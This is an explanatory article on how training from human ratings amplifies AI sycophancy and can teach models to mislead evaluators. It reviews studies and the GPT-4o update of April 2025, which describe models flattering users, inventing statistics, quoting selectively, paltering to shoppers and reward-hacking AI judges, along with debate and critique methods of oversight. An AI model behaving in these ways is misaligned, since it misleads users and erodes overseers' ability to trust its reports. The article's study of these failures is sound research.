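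The Decoder reports a case in which someone had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether this was acceptable. The most popular human reply was that visitors to such parks are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o replied that the person's intention to clean up was "commendable" and that it was unfortunate the park had no bins.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an affirming or a non-affirming model. Affirmation made people more convinced that they were right, by 25 per cent in the live conversations and by 43 and 62 per cent in the imagined disputes. It also made them less willing to apologise or otherwise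 repair the relationship.

Participants nevertheless rated the affirming answers about 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. They trusted the source of those answers more and were 13 per cent more likely to say they would return to it with similar questions. Many described sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair". Someone who mistakes flattery for a neutral assessment has no reason to mark it down, so a thumbs-up from them would reward the model for an answer that misled them.

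These experiments measured what people preferred but did not train a model on their ratings. They also had no neutral condition, because participants often read supposedly neutral replies as affirming. Part of the difference may therefore arise because people dislike criticism rather than because they like praise. In training, however, either would give the affirming answer the higher score.

### How training enlarges a bias

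In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out how training affects such a bias. They start from the ideal solution of the training objective, which multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(β × r), where r is the answer's score and β is the optimisation pressure.

Take a prompt in which the user states something false. Let A be 1 for an answer that agrees with him and 0 for one that corrects him, so that the average of A is the rate of agreement. To find the new rate, take the average of A × exp(β × r) over the old model's answers, and divide it by Z, the average of exp(β × r) alone. Division by Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Subtracting the old rate leaves

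new rate − old rate = Cov(A, exp(β × r)) / Z

Cov is the covariance, again over the old model's answers. It is positive if answers that agree tend to have larger weights exp(β × r) than the others, and negative if they tend to have smaller weights. This is the paper's covariance theorem, and it holds for any behaviour that can be measured in an answer, such as rudeness or length.

For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the formula becomes easier to use. Write p for the old rate of agreement, m₁ for the average weight of the agreeing answers, and m₀ for that of the corrections. Then

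new rate − old rate = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Suppose the base model agrees with the user's mistake about boiling water 20 per cent of the time. Every agreeing answer scores 0.5, every correction scores 0, and β is 2. An agreeing answer has a weight of exp(1), about 2.72, and a correction has a weight of 1. Z is 0.2 × 2.72 + 0.8 × 1, or 1.34. Agreement rises by 0.2 × 0.8 × 1.72 / 1.34, or about 0.20, which takes it from 20 to about 40 per cent.

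If the base model agrees only 1 per cent of the time, the same scores and the same β raise the rate only to about 2.7 per cent. The factor p × (1 − p) is about 0.01 in this case, compared with 0.16 in the first. Raters' bias therefore has little effect on a model that already answers confidently and correctly but more on one that is unsure of the fact, so the result depends as much on what the model learned in pretraining as on what the raters prefer.

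This protection weakens under strong pressure. If β were 10 instead of 2, an initial agreement rate of 1 per cent would rise to 60 per cent, and an initial rate of 20 per cent would rise to 97 per cent.

When β is small, exp(β × r) is close to 1 + β × r, and the change in the rate is approximately

β × p × (1 − p) × (mean score of agreeing answers − mean score of corrections)

The direction then depends only on which group has the higher mean score. Shapira and colleagues call this the mean-gap condition. With a β of 0.1 in the boiling-water case, the formula gives a rise of 0.8 percentage points, almost exactly the true value.

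Under stronger pressure, a few answers with extreme scores can affect the result more than the mean score does. Suppose all corrections score 1, while 99 in 100 agreeing answers score 0 and the remaining one scores 5. The mean score of agreement is then only 0.05, so a developer who compared only averages would expect agreement to become rarer, as it does under weak pressure. But with a β of 2, an answer that scores 5 has a weight of about 22,000, compared with 7.4 for a correction. Agreement then rises from 20 to 88 per cent, and nearly all of it consists of answers that score 5.

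### From raters' choices to the gap in scores

A comparison can create a gap between agreement and correction only if one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects him, because a choice between two answers of the same kind doesn't show which kind is better. Shapira and colleagues therefore measure raters' bias on mixed pairs, which have one answer of each kind. For each pair, they convert the probability P that raters prefer the agreeing answer to log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)). The bias is the average of these log-odds over all mixed pairs.

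If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters exactly, each pair's log-odds equals the difference between its two scores, so the average bias equals the gap in mean scores. The gap of 0.5 in the boiling-water case corresponds to raters choosing agreement 62 per cent of the time. This fairly mild preference was enough to double the rate of agreement. If the Bradley-Terry model fits only approximately, the conclusion still holds as long as the bias is large compared with the error of the fit.

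Even when raters usually choose agreement, training may not make a model more agreeable, because one very good correction can outweigh a mild, widespread preference for agreement. Suppose the agreeing answer wins 60 per cent of the time against nine out of ten corrections, but only 1 per cent of the time against the tenth, which is exceptionally clear. Agreement wins 54 per cent of all comparisons. But the log-odds of agreement winning are about +0.41 for each of the nine and −4.6 for the tenth, so their average is slightly negative, and weak optimisation would make the model correct the user more often.

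The paper suggests that raters might be biased because they find agreement more supportive, even when they don't share the user's belief, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if shared mistakes matter much, the bias should be strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, as with thumbs-up clicks. Chatbot Arena's voters, who judge answers to their own messages, showed the strongest lean of any group towards agreement on mistaken moral claims, which fits the conjecture. But they did not show the strongest lean overall, and the collections differ in too many ways to provide a proper test.

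### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour answers that agree with a user's mistake. They used factual questions to which a user had added a wrong suggestion or an unjustified challenge. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The answers that endorsed the mistake had the higher mean score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. On the rest, the corrections had an equal or higher mean score.

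They then favoured high scores more strongly through best-of-N selection, which generates N answers from a model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. In the extreme case where every agreeing answer outscores every correction, and the model agrees in 20 per cent of its answers, the best of 4 answers agrees 59 per cent of the time and the best of 16 agrees 97 per cent of the time. In the opposite case, where every correction outscores every agreeing answer, the best of 4 agrees less than 0.2 per cent of the time.

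As predicted, sycophancy rose with N on prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on prompts where correction scored higher. A model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic over the full set of prompts than the version with supervised fine-tuning only. The researchers measured the scores on answers from a model they had instructed to agree or disagree, and these may differ from the answers it would give without that instruction. The scores still predicted the results of selecting among ordinary answers.

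Optimisation can therefore make a model less sycophantic if the ratings favour correction. The earlier experiments on Claude 2 are consistent with this. When Sharma and colleagues used its reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the answers became less likely to adopt a user's wrong suggestion or repeat the user's misattribution of a poem. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to repeat such misattributions and to tailor its feedback on a text to the user's opinion of it. The model was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so pretraining and supervised fine-tuning had probably contributed too.

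### A penalty for agreement

If the ratings can't be improved, a developer could change the score instead. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from every answer that agrees with a false claim. Where m₁ is greater than m₀, the penalty is

(1/β) × log(m₁ / m₀)

and otherwise it is zero. In the boiling-water case, this gives ½ × log(2.72), or 0.5, which cancels the raters' preference exactly and leaves agreement at 20 per cent. The paper proves that, of all the models that agree no more often than the base model, the one produced by this penalty is the closest to what ordinary training would have produced. Everything else that the ratings taught changes as little as possible.

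The proposal stops sycophancy from growing but doesn't remove the initial 20 per cent. The paper derives the penalty without testing it, though it cites 2024 experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the score reduced sycophancy. The proposal also needs a reliable way to detect agreement, which people often express indirectly, and optimisation may lead the model to answers that the detector misses.

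The penalty applies only when the user's claim is false, so the developer also has to know which claims are false. That is easy for claims about boiling points, but for a disputed diagnosis or a new scientific question, the developer would need the knowledge that the raters lacked.

### When a rising score means falling quality

The reward model only approximates the raters' judgements, so training can exploit its mistakes as well as theirs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how much harm exploiting the reward model's mistakes does. Asking people to judge every stage of every training run would have been too expensive, so they used InstructGPT's reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers, then optimised language models against the smaller ones.

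The smaller reward model's score kept rising, while the larger one's score, which stood for true quality, rose at first and then fell. This is over-optimisation, an example of Goodhart's law (a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target).

The researchers found a simple formula for the curve. Let d be the square root of the average log(p_new/p_old) in the training penalty, known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For best-of-N selection,

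true quality = d × (a − b × d)

where a and b depend on the reward model. Quality peaks at d = a/(2b), and at twice that distance it is back where it started. The researchers chose this formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and then confirmed it with up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the second d, which gives a slower decline.

Random errors in the scores would not explain the fall in quality. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. On average, half of a high score then comes from quality and half from error, so picking higher-scoring answers raises quality half as fast as the score but never lowers it. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the errors must follow some other pattern or something other than noise causes the fall. One possible cause is that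 the reward model judges unfamiliar answers poorly.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point had mainly the same effect as stopping earlier. It did not improve the quality reached at a given distance from that point, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same kind of curve fits methods that train directly on preferences. It used GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for true quality.

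More ratings allow developers to optimise a model further safely, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on how much ratings can improve quality. This limit grows roughly with the square root of either the divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. A developer with 10,000 comparisons would need about 100 million to double the useful divergence, and the gain in quality would grow by only 41 per cent. The formula accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in experiments that used up to 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters.

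In these experiments, "true quality" means the judgement of a model built to predict preferences. Over-optimisation in this sense produces answers that the raters would dislike if they saw them, whereas sycophancy can produce answers that they like. A more accurate reward model, or a larger set of ratings from the same people, would reduce over-optimisation but reproduce the raters' liking for sycophantic answers more faithfully.

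### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into several of these problems at once with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users and, by OpenAI's account, also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On Sunday the company changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

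OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of its two explanations, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. In the second, on 2 May, OpenAI said the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and an added reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It added that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers, and had probably amplified the shift.

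The clicks could have had this effect with less than half the total weight. Suppose the main signal scores a correction 0.5 above agreement, while users' clicks score agreement 1 above correction. If the main signal has 80 per cent of the weight, correction is ahead by 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1, or 0.2. If its share falls to 60 per cent, agreement is ahead by 0.1, so training pushes the model towards agreement even though neither signal has changed. These numbers are only an illustration, because OpenAI did not publish the weights it used. The company called its explanation an early assessment, and it did not report results for a version trained without the clicks, which would have shown how much they contributed.

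OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because of the users' response. OpenAI judged the trial partly by thumbs-up clicks and side-by-side preferences, the same kind of evidence that had probably helped cause the problem. If users prefer affirming answers, as Cheng's participants did, a more sycophantic model can pass such a trial more easily than an honest one.

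OpenAI said afterwards that it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process, give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release even when user trials went well.

### Sycophancy in newer models

Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants from 2023 and found them easy to sway. When a user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent, with Llama 2 the most affected and GPT-4 the least.

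Models were still sycophantic in research published in 2026, particularly when they had information about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages designed to get a model to agree when it shouldn't, and tested 14 models on them. Placing a matching profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. An earlier conversation also raised it, even one from a different user. A long analytical text with no personal content lowered it slightly. OpenAI had noticed in 2025 that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

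The 6.97-point increase from adding a profile shows that the same model, with no further training, can give a user a more sycophantic answer because of what it has read about them. The increase was measured on messages chosen to be difficult, so it doesn't give the rate in ordinary use. It also can't be compared with the 2023 figures to show how much models have improved.

Replacing human raters with AI judges doesn't necessarily remove the bias either. The same researchers searched for values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make an automated judge favour agreement, and wrote scoring rubrics that emphasised or suppressed each one. They then trained a small Llama model against these rubrics for 1,000 steps. Inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher with the rubrics that emphasised the values. The effect was modest, and values picked at random raised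 sycophancy in some cases and lowered it in others. The bias in this experiment came from how the judge turned a reasonable instruction to be supportive into a score, not from human raters preferring sycophantic answers.

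## Can training on ratings make wrong answers harder to catch?

A rater can catch a flattering but wrong answer about a boiling point by looking up the figure. Checking a long program, or an argument about a long story, can take more time than a rater has, which leads many raters to judge such answers on partial evidence. Training on their ratings can raise approval by improving the answers or by making their mistakes harder to find.

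### Three scores for the same answer

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three scores for an answer. True correctness is what careful experts would establish without a time limit. The human verdict is what one person decides in a few minutes. The training score is an automatic imitation of that verdict, usually from a reward model. Training directly raises only the training score.

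If people share the reward model's mistakes, they will approve the answers that exploit them, and the developer will see what looks like progress.

To measure all three scores, Wen and colleagues needed tasks with known answers. Their reading task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average 5,000 tokens. For each question, they kept the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and write an argument for it. The answer key came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. The programming task came from APPS, whose problems have an average of 34 unit tests each. A unit test runs the code on a given input and checks the output, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

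The researchers trained two models with 7 billion parameters each, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek Coder for programming. For reading, they tried one reward model trained on people's judgements of arguments about the same kind of question and another trained on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they watched how people checked code. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers scored programs during training by whether they passed the two simplest tests in APPS. This score correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts. True correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49.

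Wen and colleagues then hired people to judge answers to 250 questions per task, without telling them whether an answer came from before or after the training. The 35 reading evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question and could see the passage. A passage of 5,000 tokens has almost 4,000 words and takes about a quarter of an hour to read, so they only had time to search it for relevant parts. The ten programming evaluators were students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per question and could run the code on their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts.

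Approval rose in all three set-ups, while correctness barely changed.

| Task and training score | Rise in approval (points) | Mistaken verdicts, before and after (%) | Wrong answers accepted, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

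The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase. In the first reading set-up, evaluators misjudged the trained model's answers 58.5 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

Carelessness doesn't explain the change either. Error rates rose for 71 to 90 per cent of the evaluators, depending on the set-up. The programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's code and wrote slightly more tests for it.

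### How the wrong answers became convincing

Before the training, many wrong answers had obvious flaws, such as an argument that switched from defending one choice to defending the other, or an irrelevant quotation. After the training, the arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more plausible. On a question about open-access journals, the trained model supported a wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, and an evaluator gave those statistics as a reason for agreeing. The model also quoted real lines from a passage selectively, which could mislead even someone who checked the quotations.

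Before training, wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, some passed all three to five of an evaluator's tests but still failed most of the full set. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8 per cent of the APPS tests and the earlier model's passed 58.3 per cent, but the evaluator caught only the earlier model's program, because its clear structure made the mistake easy to find. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on their own simple tests. These programs also had fewer of the errors that people look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

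Training that rewards code for passing two simple tests will favour code that handles simple inputs, and evaluators who write simple tests will then approve it. This can happen without the model planning a deception.

The researchers also tried to detect wrong answers with a probe, a small classifier that reads the activity inside a network. The probe spotted flawed code almost perfectly in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to produce it, but it did little better than guessing on the models in this experiment.

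In an appendix, Wen and colleagues report training models on true correctness instead of on a score that imitated human verdicts. Correctness rose, but evaluators' approval rose only slightly in one task and fell in the other. Evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers increased much less than it had with the imitated verdicts. In the reading task, the new score rewarded only the choice of answer, so the arguments stayed unconvincing and evaluators often said they were unsure. A developer who compared the models by approval alone would therefore have preferred the ones trained on imitated verdicts, which had not become more correct.

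### Was the reading task fair?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) had planned to build on this work but found a serious problem in its code. Their paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reports that the training program cut each story to about 480 tokens, a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o, given the full and shortened versions, judged that in about 86 to 88 per cent of cases the shortened one no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The language model could therefore seldom work out the right answer, and the reward models, which were not given the story at all, had no way of recognising it.

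When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, the trained models chose the same letter, either A or B, for about 98 per cent of questions. This is a sensible strategy for a model that can't find the answer and is scored only on how good its argument sounds.

They then repeated the training that used Chatbot Arena votes, this time giving both models the full story. This required a newer language model, Llama 3.1 8B, which could take in longer texts. They also had it reason before choosing an answer. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, compared with about 50 per cent throughout the original experiment. When they kept the new model and prompts but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain depended on access to the full story.

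The re-run covered only one of the three set-ups. About 28 per cent of the answers were still wrong after training, and they may have been more convincing than before, but no human evaluators judged them. The programming result is also less vulnerable to the critique. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. But in a longer online version of the critique, the researchers write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if this accounted for most of the effect.

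Wen's team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They pointed out that popular training software often shortens inputs, and said they had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who lack the time to check a long text. Many raters do lack that time, but withholding the whole story went too far, because a hurried person can still search it for a quotation, as Wen's evaluators could, and the reward model could not.

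The experiment is good evidence that people accept more wrong answers from a model after it is trained on a score that can't depend on whether its answers are true. It doesn't show how often ordinary human feedback training has this effect. Chandna and colleagues agree that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback, but they doubt that the experiment shows much about training on hired raters' judgements.

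### Reporting the truth or reporting what a person would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a general form of the problem. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible series of actions, and people choose the series whose predicted video looks best. Some series would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, so the video would look fine even though the diamond was gone. To predict that video correctly, the system must in some sense represent the tampering.

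People could avoid such plans if they could ask the system whether the diamond was really there. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider training a "reporter", an added part of the network that answers questions using the predictor's internal state. The reporter could do well either as a direct translator, which puts what the predictor represents into words, or as a human simulator, which predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

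Suppose training uses 100 videos, and the question is always whether the diamond is still there. In 90 of them, a person can see the correct answer. In the other ten, someone has swapped the diamond for a perfect fake. If a reporter earns one point whenever its answer matches the label, the totals are:

| Videos used and who labels them | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 90 clear videos, labelled by viewers | 90 | 90 |
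| All 100 videos, labelled by viewers | 90 | 100 |
| All 100 videos, labelled by someone who tests the diamond | 100 | 90 |

If training leaves out the difficult videos, the direct translator and the simulator score equally, so training doesn't change their relative likelihood. If direct translation was four times as likely as simulation before training, it is still four times as likely afterwards. Including the difficult videos with viewers' labels rewards the simulator for copying the viewers' mistakes, and only labels from someone who has examined the diamond favour the translator.

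Real training may also break the tie by favouring whichever method is easier to learn. Christiano and colleagues worried that this could be the human simulator and looked for ways to penalise it. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers are hard to predict, since a translator draws on details that a viewer can't see. The Alignment Research Center, which published the original report, gives a counterexample in its *ELK prize results*. A reporter could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a viewer would consider possible. Its answers would then be hard to predict without giving any more information about the vault.

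The argument shows that ratings can fail to favour honesty, but not that they produce dishonesty. One objection in the online discussion *Article review: discovering latent knowledge* is that mistakes in a reward don't automatically select a model that exploits them, because rewards strengthen particular computations inside the network. A model that already reports what it represents might keep doing so, even if a few labelling errors would reward something else. Whether it does depends on how it starts out and how often the labels reward the alternative.

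The differing results on the reading task fit this account. When the reward model couldn't see the story, it couldn't tell correct answers from plausible wrong ones, and accuracy did not improve. When it could see the story, correct answers could earn higher scores than plausible wrong ones, and accuracy rose by 23 points.

### Indifference to truth

A model may give more false answers because it has become worse at recognizing what is true, or because its answers depend less on what it represents as true. Liang, Hu and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities in *Machine Bullshit* (2025). The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech produced with indifference to whether it is true.

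They simulated an online shop in which an AI assistant helps a customer choose a product. The customer wants a particular feature but can see only the prices. The researchers controlled whether the assistant's information said that the cheapest product had the feature, said that it didn't, or left this out. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded the customer's immediate satisfaction. For Llama 3 8B, the percentages of answers claiming that the product had the feature were:

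| The assistant's information | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5 | 97.8 |
| The feature is not mentioned | 20.9 | 84.5 |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8 | 67.9 |

To see whether the model had lost track of the facts, Liang and colleagues also put each statement to it as a multiple-choice question. They took the probability it gave to "true" as a measure of its belief, p, and recorded its claim to the customer, y, as 1 for true or 0 for false. Their Bullshit Index is

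index = 1 − |correlation between p and y|

If the model's claims closely follow its beliefs, the correlation is near 1 and the index is near 0. The index would also be near 0 for a model that always claimed the opposite of what it believed, because a consistent liar still has to keep track of the truth. If the claims are unrelated to the beliefs, the index is 1. The index rose by about 0.29 after training, and the researchers conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth rather than more confused about it. This resembles the finding that post-training makes a model agree with a user more but barely changes how it retrieves the correct answer.

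The probability a model assigns to a multiple-choice answer is only a rough measure of its belief, and training can also change how the model responds to that format. Even without this measure, the changes in the model's claims are large enough to matter. They occurred under conditions that strongly favour pleasing falsehoods, because the rating came before the customer could find out whether the product had the feature.

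The study also counted paltering, which means using literally true statements to mislead, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its high risk. Paltering became much more common in the shop, and the estimated harm it did to customers' choices nearly doubled. On two broader sets of prompts, it increased by only about 4 and 8 per cent. These counts are less reliable than the claims about products because an AI judge made them, and people shown the same answers hardly agreed on what counted as paltering. The study included larger models such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only to test the effects of prompts and political topics, so it doesn't show how human feedback training affected them.

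### Evidence, experts and more raters

One response is to make answers easier to check. In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to search the web and attach quotations, so that raters could judge whether a claim had support without doing their own research. Raters preferred its answers to the most popular human answers on a Reddit forum 69 per cent of the time. DeepMind's Sparrow, which Glaese, McAleese and colleagues described in 2022, also cited evidence from the web. Raters found its answers to factual questions plausible and supported by the evidence 78 per cent of the time.

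Both results are now several years old, and they measure whether raters were satisfied with the answer or its evidence, not whether the answer was true. Nakano and colleagues warned that a capable model might choose the sources that people would find most convincing. The selective quotations in Wen's reading task are an example of this. Checking a quotation rules out an invented source, but a rater who sees only that quotation can't know what the model left out.

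Raters with more expertise or more time should also help, since the answer key for the reading task came from people without a time limit. Wen and colleagues did not vary either factor in their evaluations, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect either would remove. Some expertise was not enough, since students who could program and run the code still accepted 48 per cent of the wrong programs after the model was trained.

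Adding more raters of the same kind can make a wrong answer more likely to be accepted. Suppose three raters judge a wrong answer independently and the majority decides. If each accepts it 41 per cent of the time, as in the reading task before training, the majority accepts it 37 per cent of the time. If each accepts it 65 per cent of the time, as after training, the majority accepts it 72 per cent of the time. Voting removes some of the random errors in individual verdicts but reinforces mistakes that most raters make.

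### Critiques and debate

A language model can also help a rater by looking for mistakes. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that people noticed about 50 per cent more flaws in summaries when they could read critiques written by a model. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a model to criticise code. Reviewers preferred its critiques to those of paid humans in 63 per cent of cases involving naturally occurring errors. The model also reported bugs that did not exist, so a person still had to decide which criticisms were right.

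In debate, one model defends an answer, another attacks it, and a judge decides which model wins. Its supporters hope that pointing out a mistake is easier than hiding it from a capable opponent, so that even a weak judge can reach the right verdict.

Early tests of debate with human judges had mixed results. One- or two-turn debates between people did not significantly improve judges' accuracy on QuALITY. A 2023 study found that debate helped when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did. In 2024, Khan and colleagues had models debate stories the judges could not read, with a tool that checked whether quotations were genuine. Human judges reached 88 per cent accuracy, compared with 60 per cent without a debate.

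Those studies tested whether debate helps a judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, tested whether it still helps after a model has trained against the judge for many steps and had time to find the judge's weaknesses. Reward hacking means raising a score by exploiting its errors, and RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, much stronger than those in Wen's experiments, on difficult mathematics problems. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. It never saw the answer key, which the researchers used only to measure the results.

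In ordinary training, the judge read each solution and decided whether its final answer was correct. The model's score kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge became steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is the pattern Wen and colleagues had looked for, on a task the model could learn, but with an AI judge instead of a person.

In debate training, the same model played both the solver and a critic, which read the solution and wrote a short critique before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six of the eight votes accepted it, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25, so each vote to reject raised the critic's reward. The judge's ability to tell right from wrong now held steady for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

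| Training | Highest accuracy on problems held back for testing (%) |
|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6 |
| AI judge with a critic | 74.7 |
| Answer key | 77.3 |

The critic added two points, closing about 45 per cent of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on the answer key. Kenton and colleagues think it matters more that accuracy did not later decline. Without an answer key, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

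A critic can also exploit the judge. In early trials with no length limit, critics wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long texts. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but stopped critics from explaining complicated mistakes in full. With an even weaker judge, the solver learned to exploit the judge's errors sooner, although letting the solver reply to the critique offset this.

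Other experiments from 2026, which Kenton and colleagues review, suggest that the benefit depends on the details. Wells and colleagues also trained models to debate mathematics. The solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with false criticisms. Gould and colleagues found that adding a critic improved accuracy but optimising the critic against the solver added little. Elasky and colleagues, who used debate without training, found that it helped only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

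Critics are well suited to mathematics because they can briefly point out a faulty step that the judge can check for itself. If a critic says that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, the judge has a reason to doubt the opposite claim, but still needs some knowledge of physics, or a source, to decide which is right.

### Modelling what raters believe

The remaining reply is to accept that raters will sometimes be mistaken and try to interpret their ratings accordingly. Lang and Forré (2025) illustrate this in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* with an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People who watched videos of the hand sometimes rated it highly because they thought it was holding the ball when it was only in front of the ball. A developer who knew what the raters believed could count the high rating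 in favour of grasping instead of hovering.

Lang and Forré describe behaviour by its features, such as whether the hand grasps the ball. A rater attaches a value to each feature, and gives a rating equal to

sum over features of (strength the rater believes the feature has × its value)

The developer wants a score that uses the same values but replaces the believed strengths with the real ones. Suppose a rater gives 1 to a video in which she believes the hand is grasping the ball, and 0 to one in which she can see that it isn't. The value of grasping must then be 1. In the first video the hand was only in front of the ball, so the real strength of grasping was 0. The corrected score is therefore 0 × 1 = 0, whereas ordinary training would have scored that behaviour 1.

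The developer can't always recover the rater's values from her ratings. If the rater believed in every highly rated video that the hand was both grasping and lifting the ball, a rating of 1 could reflect a value of 1 for grasping, 1 for lifting, or half for each. The developer would need ratings of videos in which the rater believed only one was happening. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when the rater's beliefs vary enough to cover all the combinations of features that can really occur.

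Raters' beliefs about a system's abilities can also affect which behaviour they prefer, as an experiment in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) found. The paper gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A rater who expects perfect driving may prefer the cliff road, and training on that preference could be disastrous if the car drives worse than expected.

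In a simulation, the computer records where the robot's hand really was. For a factual answer, the feature that matters is whether the answer is true, and a developer who could measure that directly would not need the rater. Lang and Forré suggest that a large model's internal features might supply the missing information, if someone can translate them into the features that people care about. This proposal is preliminary, and they have not tested it. It would also have to overcome the difficulty with the vault, which is distinguishing a translation of what the model represents from a prediction of what a person would believe.

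## Can feedback teach a model how sure to be?

A user who can't check an answer could still use an honest estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. A model might be right 99 per cent of the time about boiling points but only 40 per cent about minor historical dates. If it gave those figures with its answers, the user would know which ones to look up. Comparisons and ordinary right-or-wrong marks don't reward a model for such estimates, but some other scoring methods do.

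### How researchers measure calibration

Calibration is the match between how sure a model is and how often it is right. To measure it, researchers group a model's answers by its confidence in them and count how many in each group are correct. The table shows invented results for two models that each answered 300 questions.

| Confidence (%) | Answers | Correct, model A | Correct, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
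| 50 | 100 | 50 | 45 |
| 70 | 100 | 70 | 55 |
| 90 | 100 | 90 | 65 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated. Model B is overconfident by 5, 15 and 25 percentage points, or 15 points on average. This average, usually written as 0.15, is the expected calibration error.

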